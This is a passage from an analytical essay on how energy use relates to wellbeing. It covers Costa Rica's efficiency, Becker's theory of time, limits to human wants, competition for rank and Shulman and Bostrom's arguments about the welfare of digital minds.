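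Evidence from within countries helps somewhat. Vogel and colleagues cite a study of households in Nepal, Vietnam and Zambia suggesting that better collective services could meet basic needs without more energy. Costa Rica raised its HDI for thirty years on fairly stable energy use, and neither its climate nor its distant past changed in that time.

Frugal countries also benefit from medicine and technology developed in richer ones. But that can't explain why Costa Rica does as well as Kuwait, because Kuwait buys the same vaccines and antibiotics and has more money to spend on them.

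### Whether growth pays for public services

Clinics, schools and power lines cost money, so a country may have to grow before it can afford good provisioning. Consistent with this, every country with good provisioning in Vogel and colleagues' data is fairly rich and uses a lot of energy. But they argue that good provisioning doesn't inherently take much energy. A study of India, Brazil and South Africa estimated that building the infrastructure for decent living would take less than 5 GJ per person a year. Costa Rica and Uruguay run strong democracies on modest amounts of energy.

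This reply addresses energy, but the objection is about money. Amartya Sen gives a better answer. He argues that basic health care and schooling require mostly labour, and wages are low in poor countries, so a poor country can afford more of both than its income suggests. Sri Lanka is a good example. But low wages don't make imported scanners or power stations cheaper, and a government with a tiny tax base can't hire many nurses even at low wages.

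There is less disagreement about the poorest countries than the rhetoric suggests. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues call growth in energy and material use "essential" where current use would be too little even if it were shared equally. The dispute is mainly about rich countries. University of Leeds' *Securing decent living standards for all while cutting energy use* (2021), which announced Vogel and colleagues' results, quotes a call for "degrowth", the deliberate scaling down of production in rich economies. Vogel and colleagues' data show that rich countries use more energy than these six needs require, but not what would happen to public services, pensions or jobs if those economies deliberately shrank.

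Costa Rica's example can't settle that dispute either, because its economy had to grow to reach its current income of $23,417 per person, slightly above the world average of $20,327. Its record suggests that a country can match Kuwait's life expectancy with a much lower income, but not that it could have done so without growth.

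## Limited time and attention

A family in Costa Rica that became ten times richer could eat better, travel further and own more things, but it would still have only 24 hours a day to enjoy all this. Limited time could explain some of the diminishing returns to income and energy.

### Combining goods and hours

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats the household as a small factory that combines goods with hours to produce what people want. Seeing a play takes a theatre, actors and the playgoer's evening. Sleeping takes a bed and a night. Each person faces two limits a day:

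spending on goods = wage × hours worked + other income

hours worked + all other hours = 24

People can turn hours into money by working, so Becker combines the two limits into one:

spending on goods + wage × hours not worked = wage × 24 + other income

The right-hand side is the person's "full income". The full price of an activity is the cost of the goods plus the pay the person gives up by not working. Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes $10 of ingredients and two hours, while a takeaway costs $30 and takes half an hour. The home-cooked dinner has the lower full price for someone who earns $8 an hour ($26 against $34), but the takeaway does for someone who earns $80 an hour ($70 against $170). Becker used this reasoning to explain why Americans seemed wasteful with food but careful with time, and cooked steaks rather than stews.

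To see what happens when goods multiply and hours don't, take an invented person with ten free waking hours a day, whose enjoyment follows this formula:

enjoyment = √(goods × hours)

| | $40 a day, 10 hours | $400 a day, 10 hours | $400 a day, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| Gain from one more dollar | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Gain from one more hour | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
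| Value of an hour in dollars | $4 | $40 | $4 |

Ten times the income makes this person about three times better off. Another dollar now does a third as much good as before, and another hour does three times as much. If income and hours both rose tenfold, as in the last column, enjoyment would too. Nobody can have a 100-hour day, but this shows that the fixed hours cause all of the diminishing returns in this example.

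Whether enjoyment has a ceiling depends on how well goods can replace time. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the square-root formula. Enough goods can raise enjoyment to any level only if the elasticity is at least 1. With an elasticity of one half, the same person's enjoyment would rise from 20 to 36 and could never pass 40, however rich they became. Becker cites a study of recreation by John Owen that put the elasticity below 1. This suggests that enjoyment does saturate, but we can't infer from a single estimate from the 1960s how well future goods will save or enrich time.

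### Owning more than there is time to use

Linder (1970) argues in *The Increasing Scarcity of Time* that economic growth leads people to consume more goods and spend less time with each. Someone with 500 hours a year for hobbies can spend 250 hours each on a piano and a bicycle. If they add eight more hobbies, each gets 50 hours. Possessions also take time to look after. Living Economics' *The Harried Leisure Class* gives the example of people who buy a swimming pool and then spend so long cleaning it that they have little time to swim.

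Staffan Linder, a Swedish economist, expected people to consume faster, buy more expensive versions of things and do several things at once. He also expected them to spend less time on activities such as singing or political debate, because having more goods does little to improve them. In *The Harried Leisure Class*, a review of Linder's book, Godbey stresses that Linder predicted people would feel rushed, not that they would work longer hours.

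According to *Time poverty is a problem partly of perception and partly of distribution* (2017), a Gallup poll found in 2011 that better-paid Americans felt more short of time, even when they spent as many hours on jobs and housework as others. But the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found from time diaries that Americans' leisure increased between 1965 and 2003, especially among people with less education.

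There is less evidence that richer people pack more into each hour. Godbey quotes the sociologist Erwin Scheuch, who worked on a 1965 time-diary study of 12 countries. Early tests gave Scheuch's team the impression that educated people in industrial societies were more likely to do several things at once. This is consistent with Linder, but education and city life could produce the same habit even if income had no effect.

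Becker's model also implies that the source of income matters. A lawyer who spends an hour reading a novel gives up an hour's pay, whereas someone living on dividends loses no income. If wages are much of the reason people feel rushed, those who got rich without working would feel less rushed, though they would still lack time for everything they could afford.

### More expensive hours

People who can't get more hours can put more resources into each one. Klein, Drews and colleagues (2021), in *How work patterns affect leisure activities and energy consumption*, list the energy that Finns use per hour of various activities. The figures come from Jalas and Juntunen (2015), in *Energy intensive lifestyles*, and include the energy used to make the goods involved:

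| Activity | kWh per hour | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Free-time trips | 35.7 | 25 |
| Eating, including cooking | 15.0 | 11 |
| Shopping and services | 12.3 | 9 |
| Cultural events | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Reading | 1.4 | 1 |
| Television | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sport | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A Finn who replaced an hour of reading a day with an hour of travel would use about 45 GJ more a year at these rates, three times the 15.3 GJ a year that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate a person needs for a decent life. The increase would be smaller if the Finn already owned a car, because the averages include the energy used to make it.

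Flying uses about 175 times as much energy per hour as reading. An airliner burns roughly 3 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 km, which at 850 km/h comes to about 250 kWh per passenger each hour.

The activities that use the most energy aren't the ones people enjoy most. Papathanasopoulou (2023) cites a mid-1980s ranking of activities by enjoyment, similar in Britain and the United States, that put leisure outside the home first and travel below paid work. Tim Jackson, an ecological economist, describes a British study in which eating and commuting caused nearly 4 kg of carbon emissions per hour, compared with about 1 kg for leisure. But people often travel to reach the leisure they enjoy, and the Finnish figure for sport leaves out the drive to the pool. French figures that include such trips, but not the energy used to make goods, put sport and outings at 5.7 kWh per hour, about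 six times as much as quiet leisure at home.

Some people could enjoy their time more while using less energy. Fearon, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *How will we use our time in a postgrowth future of sustainable wellbeing*, model daily life in Finland, France and Britain in 2050 and find that changes in how people use their time could both raise wellbeing and lower emissions. However, *How energy demand and wellbeing change as we use our time differently* (2024) finds that COVID-19 lockdown in Britain reduced energy use but harmed the wellbeing of younger people and those living alone.

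Money seems to affect energy use more than free time does. Klein and colleagues find that when a typical full-time employee works 1% less, energy use outside work is 0.22% higher in Finland and 0.25% higher in France, with income held roughly constant. They also cite a Swedish study in which income fell along with working hours. In that study, 1% less work was associated with about 0.7% less energy use, because the lower income reduced energy use more than the extra free time raised it.

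### Paid help and doing several things at once

Paying other people to do chores also frees up hours. Britons already rely heavily on work done abroad, often at lower wages. By McElroy and O'Neill's measure, people of working age in Britain average about 27 hours of paid work a week, while British consumption requires 68 hours of work a week per working-age person. If all wages were equal, a person would have to work an hour to pay for an hour of someone else's help.

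Machines avoid this problem because their work doesn't use up anyone's time. Washing machines already save people a lot of time, and AI assistants could do the same for paperwork, shopping and planning. But the possible gain is limited. If chores take up three of a person's ten free hours, eliminating them leaves 43% more time for everything else. A machine can book a concert and drive someone there, but attending it still takes up the person's evening.

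Doing several things at once can make better use of an hour, as long as the activities don't compete for attention. Music goes well with cooking, but few people can follow two films at once. Godbey describes someone who watches television while reading the newspaper and eating dinner. If two activities each give 60% of their usual enjoyment when combined, the hour is worth 1.2 ordinary hours, but at 40% each, the person would have been better off doing just one. Godbey thinks the faster pace has taken some of the pleasure out of everything from eating to sex, but offers no measurements.

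### Buying more years

Rich people can also try to live longer. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argue that this explains why health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. Life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years over the same period.

In the simplest version of their model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is:

wellbeing = years of life × enjoyment per year

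People divide their income between consumption, which makes each year better, and health care, which adds years. The best division satisfies this condition:

health spending / consumption = (% more life from 1% more health spending) / (% more enjoyment from 1% more consumption)

As people get richer, 1% more consumption adds less and less to the enjoyment of a year. The right-hand side therefore grows, unless extra health spending loses its effect just as fast.

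In their main case, enjoyment per year is a constant minus 1/consumption. The table uses units in which a consumption of 1 is the neutral level, where a year is neither good nor bad, and assumes a life of 80 years:

| Yearly consumption | Enjoyment per year | Extra years worth as much as doubling consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 3 |

The person with 2 units would need 40 more years of life to gain as much as from doubling their consumption. The person with 16 would need only 3, so it makes sense for them to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. In most of Hall and Jones's simulations, the best share for health care exceeds 30% by 2050.

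Other estimates also put a high price on time. The Incidental Economist's *More on the value of health and longevity* reports a calculation by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel that a year of life is worth over $350,000 to an American of about 50 and over $150,000 to one aged 80.

The result depends on how quickly consumption loses its value. Enjoyment in the table can never exceed 1, so it levels off much more sharply than a logarithm would. When Hall and Jones tried a nearly logarithmic formula, the best share to spend on health care fell slowly over time, because extra health spending has diminishing returns too. Reported happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, which fits this formula better than their main one. They support their main formula with evidence that the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death grows about twice as fast as income. Reported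 happiness and spending choices measure different things, so neither settles the question.

It is also unclear how many years of life money can buy. Within the United States, people's health spending rises proportionally much less than their income, contrary to what the model predicts. Hall and Jones reply that insurance leaves people little choice about how much to spend. Life expectancy rose by 1.7 years per decade from 1950 to 2000, but by only about two years in total from 2000 to 2024, when it reached a record 79. The Swedish data also suggest that how long people live depends a good deal on habits such as smoking, which take little money to change.

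Even large gains in lifespan would add only modestly to the time people have. Living to 120 instead of 80 gives a person 50% more time, whereas incomes can grow tenfold. Better health might matter more, because it improves the hours people already have. When Hall and Jones add quality of life to their model, a 65-year-old would give up 82% of their consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old. The figure is high partly because they assume extra consumption is worth little to people who already have plenty.

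### Spending that takes no time

The fixed number of hours in a day does not cap a person's resource use, because there is no fixed limit on how much they can use in an hour. A mid-sized private jet burns roughly 1,000 litres of fuel an hour. With four passengers, that is nearly 9 GJ each, more than half of what Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate a person needs for a year of decent living. Someone who spent all 16 waking hours of every day on board would use about 51,000 GJ a year, 180 times the American average, and new goods could use even more.

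People also buy things they don't intend to spend time using. A yacht displays its owner's wealth even while it sits in the harbour. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can* describes the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea that people copy the spending of the rich to show their status, which can lead them to value goods more and free time less. Savings, insurance and armies provide security without taking up the time of the people they protect.

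A billionaire who has run out of ways to enjoy money can still do a lot of good by giving it to people who lack good food or housing. But if everyone were rich, the recipients would also have too little time to enjoy much more. Further resources could then add many more hours of enjoyment only by supporting more people, or perhaps digital minds. Digital minds might run faster than human brains and fit more experience into a day, if they have experiences at all.

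Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, concludes that the fixed length of the day prevents everyone's needs from being fully satisfied, however abundant goods become. This could be true even if extra goods added almost nothing to a person's own enjoyment. But the length of the day doesn't limit what people want to achieve beyond their own lives. Someone who wants to cure a disease, preserve a forest for a thousand years or build a city on Mars can use almost any amount of energy and material without needing another free hour.

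## Whether human wants are limited

Most people have more modest plans than building a city on Mars. If ordinary wants stop growing at some level of income, humanity could eventually satisfy them all. If they keep growing, it still matters whether satisfying them makes people better off.

### Needs that people can satisfy

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, divided human needs into absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs would lift them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought that, barring major wars and large population growth, people could meet their absolute needs within a hundred years, when living standards in the leading countries would be four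 to eight times as high as in 1930.

Keynes meant by this that people would prefer to devote their further energies to "non-economic purposes". They might still enjoy having more, but not enough to work for it. British incomes have since grown by roughly the predicted amount, but British people of working age do nearly twice as much paid work as Keynes expected. Either their absolute needs have grown, or they are working for relative ones, or they like work more than Keynes supposed.

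Needs theorists also hold that needs are limited. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, because nobody can pursue any goal for long without them. Meeting these needs requires eleven other things, including clean water, housing, a secure childhood and education. Beyond a certain level, more of any of these adds nothing to health or autonomy. For example, a child who eats three times as much protein as she needs doesn't grow up healthier.

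The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these are the same in every culture, while the "satisfiers" that meet them vary. A child can gain understanding from a school, a library or a grandparent. Some satisfiers meet several needs at once, as breastfeeding provides both food and affection. Others defeat their own purpose, as when an arms race leaves both sides less safe. Brand-Correa and Steinberger recommend that energy research use this kind of theory rather than measure wellbeing by how people feel.

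But a short list of needs doesn't guarantee a limit on resources, because the goods and services that meet those needs can come to require more energy and material. Taking part in society now requires a phone in most countries. The resources used for health are even harder to limit. Although a healthy 30-year-old may need very little care, keeping a 95-year-old alive and well could take almost any amount of research and treatment.

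### How much money people say they want

In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022), Paul Bain describes a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. They imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and chose a lottery prize to go with it, from $10,000 to $100 billion in tenfold steps. Every prize had the same chance of winning, so people with unlimited wants should have picked the largest, which would have made them the richest person in the world. Only a minority did so in any country:

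| Country | Chose $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 39% |
| United States | 32% |
| Britain | Under 20% |
| China | 8% |
| Russia | 8% |

Most of these percentages appear in Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*. In 86% of the countries, most people wanted about $10 million or less, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*, and in India and Russia most wanted no more than $1 million. But most Americans wanted at least €95 million. Education and social status made no meaningful difference, but younger people and people in countries that accept inequality more readily chose the top prize more often.

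These wants are limited, but many of them are large. Spread over 40 years, $1 million comes to $25,000 a year, which is more than the world's average income, and $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, about twelve times the average.

The survey may also measure something other than satisfied wants. A person who needed only $1 million could have taken $100 billion and given the rest away. Those who turned it down may have disliked the idea of being that rich, or felt that choosing it would look greedy. They were also imagining a life with things that already exist, just as someone answering in 1900 couldn't have budgeted for antibiotics or air travel.

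Richard Easterlin, who described the paradox about growth and happiness, argued that wants rise along with income. His evidence came from American surveys between 1975 and 1991, which asked people which of ten goods, including a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. On average, they wanted about two more than they had, even as their incomes rose. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the data using all 11,865 participants and found that about a third had no unmet wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain objects that Easterlin used only selected parts of the data, such as people of particular ages in a particular year.

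But someone who owns all ten goods on the list can't report another unmet want, even if they want a yacht, so reported unmet wants will tend to fall as income rises, whatever else people want. Bain and Bongiorno therefore also looked at broader questions, and found that only about half of Americans wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. This is good evidence that many people aren't insatiable. But the proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so these limits can change.

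### New goods

Economists study how wants change with income by drawing Engel curves, which plot household spending on one good against income. If every curve flattens, total spending can keep growing only as long as new goods appear. Take an invented household that never wants more than $10 of food, $20 of housing and $40 of travel a day:

| Daily income | Food | Housing | Travel | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
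| $10 | $8 | $2 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 | $10 | $17 | $3 | $0 |
| $70 | $10 | $20 | $40 | $0 |
| $100 | $10 | $20 | $40 | $30 |

With $100 a day, the household has $30 it doesn't want to spend, unless someone invents a fourth good or a better version of one of the other three.

Chai and Moneta (2014), in *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, examined how British household spending in 18 categories varied with income between 1974 and 2001, adjusting for prices. They estimated the slope of each spending curve without assuming its shape in advance. In 1974, spending in every category stopped rising with income at some point, although only five categories passed a stricter statistical test. By 2001, spending in four categories no longer levelled off. The level at which spending flattened had risen in ten of the 18 categories, nearly quadrupling for clothing. For milk, it had fallen to a fifth of its 1974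 level.

Anyone who used the 1974 curve to predict spending on telephones would have missed mobile phones and the internet. Chai and Moneta suggest that firms invent new products because demand for the old ones is slowing. For example, as demand for sugar slowed, food companies introduced artificial sweeteners. The data can't show that slowing demand caused the inventions, since changes in prices and inequality also move the curves. In *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory* (2014), Moneta and Chai find that the curves shift along with the distribution of income.

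In *Engel's Treadmill*, Bohr, Mestieri and Yavuz (2023) turn this process into a model of economic growth. Richer households spend more on luxuries, which gives inventors a reason to improve those luxuries. The improvements make households richer still, until they regard the luxuries as necessities and move on to other luxuries. Each industry's share of spending rises and then falls, while the whole economy grows steadily.

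Data on 150 American product categories since the late 1950s fit the model, because prices fell more for goods that people buy more of as they get richer. Industries also peaked in much the same order in the United States as in countries that developed much later, such as South Korea, so wants seem to develop in a fairly predictable sequence. But we can't learn from the model whether the sequence ever ends, because its equations assume an endless supply of new industries.

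New wants don't have to use many resources, since people could spend extra income on singing lessons and therapy rather than larger cars. But spending has not shifted away from material goods so far. Global Justice Platform's *Defining the Target* finds that food, housing, manufacturing, energy and transport made up 53% of world spending in both 1970 and 2025, holding relative prices constant to track the quantities people buy. At current prices, the share of these sectors fell, but only because their products became cheaper relative to services such as education, and the lower relative prices encouraged people to buy more of them.

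### Light and energy

Lighting shows how far demand for a single service can grow. British income per person was 15 times as high in 2000 as in 1800, but the average person used 6,500 times as much light, according to *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006). Light had become more than 3,000 times cheaper, so spending on it only about doubled, and the share of income spent on it fell to roughly a seventh of what it had been.

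Demand for light eventually became less responsive to income. In *The long run demand for lighting* (2012), the same economists estimate that in the late nineteenth century a 1% rise in income went with up to 3.5% more light. This figure, the income elasticity of demand, fell rapidly in the twentieth century. *Long Run Demand for Energy Services*, by Roger Fouquet, finds that the elasticities for heating and passenger transport also rose and then fell. New technologies interrupted the trend, either by making a service affordable for poorer people or by offering richer people something new.

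Better technology can meet a fast-growing want with little energy. Efficient LEDs, for instance, make lighting a tiny part of the energy budget for a decent life. But use can grow faster than efficiency. ISA (2025), an international lighting alliance, quotes the International Energy Agency as saying that electricity use for lighting rose in 2022 because people used more light.

Bogmans, Kiyasseh and colleagues (2020), in *Energy, Efficiency Gains and Economic Development*, a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund, asked when total energy demand will stop growing. Their answer begins "Not anytime soon." They used data on primary energy from 97 countries between 1971 and 2017, and separated the effects of rising income from those of improving efficiency. For a stable population, the relationship is roughly:

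growth in energy use = income elasticity × income growth − efficiency gain

The income elasticity of energy demand peaks at about 1 when income per person is around $10,000, then declines slowly. Efficiency gains reduced energy demand by about 1.2% a year. In a middle-income country whose economy grows by 4% a year, energy use therefore grows by about 2.8%. In a rich country with an elasticity of 0.6 and 2% growth, efficiency gains offset the effect of growth, and energy use stays flat.

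Bogmans and colleagues estimate that efficiency gains offset the effect of rising income on energy use at about $43,000 per person, a level 15 countries had already passed. Without further efficiency gains, energy use would keep rising until income reached about $107,000. The flat energy use of many rich countries is therefore poor evidence that their residents want no more heating, travel or computing.

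The $43,000 figure is more reliable than the $107,000 one, because no country has an income high enough to test the $107,000 figure. In other versions of the equation for the same period, the peak ranges from $41,000 to $212,000, though Bogmans and colleagues distrust the version with the lowest figure. Their equation also has a peak built into its shape, so it can't be used to determine whether demand would stop growing in a much richer world.

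### Competition for rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can't satisfy everyone's desire for positional goods, whose value depends on how their owner compares with others. Only one family can live in the house with the best view in town. A degree helps someone get a good job partly by putting them ahead of people without one. If everyone gets a degree, nobody has that advantage, and some employers will start asking for a second.

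A standard model of contests shows how competition for rank can absorb resources. Suppose several people compete for one prize, and each person's chance of winning is their share of everyone's spending:

chance of winning = own spending / total spending

If the prize is worth V to each of n people, and each spends the amount that is best for them given what the others spend, this comes to V × (n − 1) / n². For a prize worth $100,000, that gives:

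| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 |

When 100 people compete for a prize, together they spend almost its full value, but only one of them wins. If each spent a tenth as much, everyone would have the same chance of winning. If they all became ten times richer and were willing to pay ten times as much to win, they would spend ten times as much on the contest. Competition for rank can therefore use up any amount of resources without raising average wellbeing.

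Not all competition for rank uses up resources. Families who bid against each other for a house mostly pass money to the seller, whereas billionaires who compete to own the longest yacht use steel and fuel. Some contests also have useful results; for example, scientists competing for a Nobel Prize may cure a disease.

Surveys suggest that many people care a lot about rank. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income, even though prices would be the same in both cases. Far fewer would accept less holiday time in order to have more than other people.

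What people buy also provides evidence. A Dutch lottery picks winning postcodes at random, and in 2011 Peter Kuhn and colleagues found that non-participants living next door to winners had more expensive cars than other non-participants.

These studies don't show what share of all spending is positional. Most purchases have several purposes; a car can impress the neighbours and also get its owner to work. The share is probably well below 100%, because people in rich countries report being more satisfied than people in poor ones.

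### Wanting and benefiting

Competition for rank is one way demand can grow without making people better off on average. Whether an individual can get more of what they want without becoming better off depends on what wellbeing is.

Hedonists think that satisfying a want often fails to improve wellbeing, because people can want things they don't enjoy. Experiments on rats by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues suggest that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. Raising the animals' dopamine made them work harder for sugar, but they showed no more sign of liking its taste. Needs theorists distinguish wants from needs. If a person already has good health and autonomy, a bigger house may satisfy a want without meeting a need.

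The simplest preference theory holds that wellbeing consists in getting what you want, so if wants have no limit, neither does the wellbeing that resources could provide. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes this theory hard to accept. Someone injects you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, so that you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and then gives you a lifetime's supply. You now satisfy a strong desire every day, but your life hardly seems better for it.

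Many preference theorists respond by counting only what people want for their lives as a whole, or what they would want if they were well informed. Under either version, a person can want more without benefiting from getting it, especially if advertising created the want.

People also want things for others. Keynes expected that it would "remain reasonable to be economically purposive for others" after people had enough for themselves. In the 33-country survey, people who chose $100 billion were more likely than other respondents to say they would use the money to help people, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values.

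The happiness data suggest that people usually benefit from getting more of what they want, but that the benefits grow much more slowly than spending. If everyone in the world could spend the $250,000 a year that a $10 million prize would provide, they would be spending about twelve times the current average income (3.6 doublings). If the associations between income and happiness are causal and hold worldwide, people would then feel about 0.4 points happier from day to day on a scale from 0 to 10, and rate their lives about 1.1 points higher.

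### What advanced technology could offer

More advanced technology might make extra resources more valuable to people who already have plenty. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where machines can do all the work, and considers what people would still have reason to want. He suggests that new goods, such as treatments that extend life or improve the mind, could keep money useful long after people have enough of today's goods.

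People differ in how long they would want to live. The Swaddle's *Global Study Finds Most People's Ideal Life Is a Happy Medium* reports on a study that asked people for their ideal lifespan. Indians gave an average of 80 years, with or without a pill that would keep them young. In Spain the average was 90 years without the pill and 500 with it, though a few enormous answers could have raised the 500 figure a lot. If the number of births each year stayed constant, 500-year lives would eventually mean about six times the population and energy use of 80-year lives.

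Personal computing could use far more energy per person. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, or 315 GJ over a year of constant use, which is more than the average American now uses for everything. A person might want hundreds of such servers to run assistants, do research or create virtual worlds. But computing might also replace other kinds of consumption, since a convincing virtual palace would take much less energy and material than a real one.

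The amount of energy people could want for space travel has no obvious upper limit. Accelerating a 100-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 45 exajoules, about a tenth of the final energy the world used in 2022. Few people would need such a ship to live well, but some would want one.

Enhancement, however, might change how much people benefit from what they have. Many people say they want only modest improvements. In the same study, the average ideal IQ was 120 in India and 130 in Spain. But someone who could remember every book they had read, or enjoy a piece of music as much the hundredth time as the first, might get much more out of each hour. We can infer little about how much such a person could gain from more resources from the relationship between income and happiness among people today.

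## Welfare per unit of energy in humans and digital minds

A gigajoule (GJ) that adds little to a rich person's welfare might add more to a poor person's, or to a digital mind's, if such minds can have welfare.

### Cost, average and margin

"More welfare per unit of energy" can refer to three different quantities. The *energy per life-year* is the energy needed to keep one person or digital mind living well for a year. The *average welfare per unit of energy* is the welfare in that year divided by the energy used. The *marginal gain* is the welfare that one more gigajoule (GJ) would add.

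Take the invented saturation curve from the first section, where each doubling of energy adds one unit of welfare until 80 GJ and nothing after that. Zero is the neutral level:

| Energy per year (GJ) | Welfare per year | Average per GJ | Gain from one more GJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 7 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 160 | 7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 320 | 7 | 0.02 | 0 |

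The person using 320 GJ averages about a quarter as much welfare per GJ as the person using 80 GJ, and gains nothing from the next GJ. If welfare kept rising logarithmically, the next GJ would add 0.0045 units, about a sixteenth of what it adds at 20 GJ.

Suppose a digital mind gets 0.01 units of welfare from every GJ, however much energy it already uses. Its average welfare per GJ is lower than that of any of these people, but an extra GJ would benefit it more than it would anyone already using 80 GJ or more. Someone dividing a surplus among existing beings should therefore compare marginal gains, while someone deciding which kind of life to create should compare averages. On average, a new person living on 80 GJ would get nearly nine times as much welfare per GJ as the digital mind.

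The average also depends on where the neutral level lies. If a year on 10 GJ were neutral, everyone's welfare would be four units lower, and the average at 20 GJ would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The marginal gains would stay the same.

### Nine routes to super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe nine ways in which digital minds could get far more welfare from resources than humans do. Some apply under any theory of welfare that allows digital minds to have it. Others depend on a particular theory, such as hedonism, a preference theory, or an "objective list" theory, which holds that things like knowledge and friendship are good for someone regardless of how they feel about them.

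| Group | Route | What would be different | Theory of wellbeing it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper living | Cost of living | No need for food, housing or transport | Any |
| Faster running | Subjective speed | Many years of experience in one calendar year | Any that counts experienced time |
| More copies | Reproductive capacity | New minds as fast as hardware allows | Any |
| Greater benefit | Hedonic skew | More time in pleasure and less in pain | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure |
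| Greater benefit | Hedonic range | Pleasures beyond human intensity | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure |
| Greater benefit | Preference strength | Stronger desires than humans have | A preference theory that can compare strength between minds |
| Greater benefit | Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, virtue, friendship and achievement | An objective list or flourishing theory |
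| Greater benefit | Mind scale | Minds of whatever size yields the most welfare | Any on which welfare isn't proportional to a mind's cost |
| More easily met benefit | Inexpensive preferences | Desires that take almost nothing to satisfy | A preference theory |

Only some of these routes lower the energy needed for a year of experience, and running a mind faster isn't one of them. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans. But a mind that draws 20 watts at human speed would draw at least 20,000 watts at a thousand times that speed. In a calendar year, it would use at least 631 GJ and live through a thousand years of experience, so each year of experience would still take at least 0.63 GJ.

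Speed changes the marginal gain from extra resources. A rich human runs out of hours in which to enjoy more goods, but a rich digital mind could spend its wealth on running faster and so experience more hours. Its returns would stay close to constant until the hardware neared its physical limits and each further increase in speed required more resources than the last. This assumes that welfare depends on experienced time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same experience, but some philosophers might count clock time instead.

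Copying also prevents diminishing returns, but only for the population as a whole. The number of minds could grow until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, and those wages might be too low for a human to live on. Owners might also delete older minds to run newer versions on the same hardware, in which case many digital minds would have short lives.

The hedonic routes rest on an argument about evolution. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasures, and they evolved because they kept our ancestors looking for food and mates. Designers of digital minds could leave them out. Pain may also have evolved to be more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Designers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance, and could try to make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. This argument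 plausibly explains why human pleasures are modest, but it isn't evidence that stronger ones are possible.

Satisfying a digital mind's preferences could provide welfare with the least energy, but this is also the least convincing account of its welfare. A digital mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. Parfit's example of an addict who satisfies a strong but pointless desire every day suggests that this would do the mind little good. Many preference theorists would exclude such desires as unreasonable, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a mind could instead want love, knowledge and achievement in a virtual world where all three are easy to get.

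Superhuman preference strength is harder to make sense of. Economists infer the strength of a person's preferences from their choices, and making all of those preferences a thousand times stronger would not change any choice. A digital mind's choices therefore can't show that it wants anything more strongly than a human does.

The best size for a mind depends on how its welfare grows with its energy use. Suppose 10,000 GJ is available and a mind's welfare is the square root of its energy use. Then 10,000 minds using 1 GJ each would have 10,000 units of welfare in total, while a single mind using all the energy would have 100. If welfare were instead the square of energy use, the single mind would have 100 million. Human-sized minds would be the best use of energy only if the pattern happened to change near human size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence. The square-root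 pattern also has the awkward implication that insects might already have more total welfare than humanity.

### Watts per mind

Shulman and Bostrom don't estimate how much energy a digital mind would need. They say only that *if* the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. Ten years of digital life against a twelfth of a year of human life is a ratio of 120. The power this leaves for each digital mind depends on which human it is compared with:

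| Human energy use | GJ per year | Watts | Watts per digital mind at a ratio of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living, best technology (final energy) | 15.3 | 485 | 4 |
| World average (final energy) | 53 | 1,680 | 14 |
| World average, 2018 (primary energy) | 79 | 2,500 | 21 |
| United States, 2018 (primary energy) | 284 | 9,000 | 75 |

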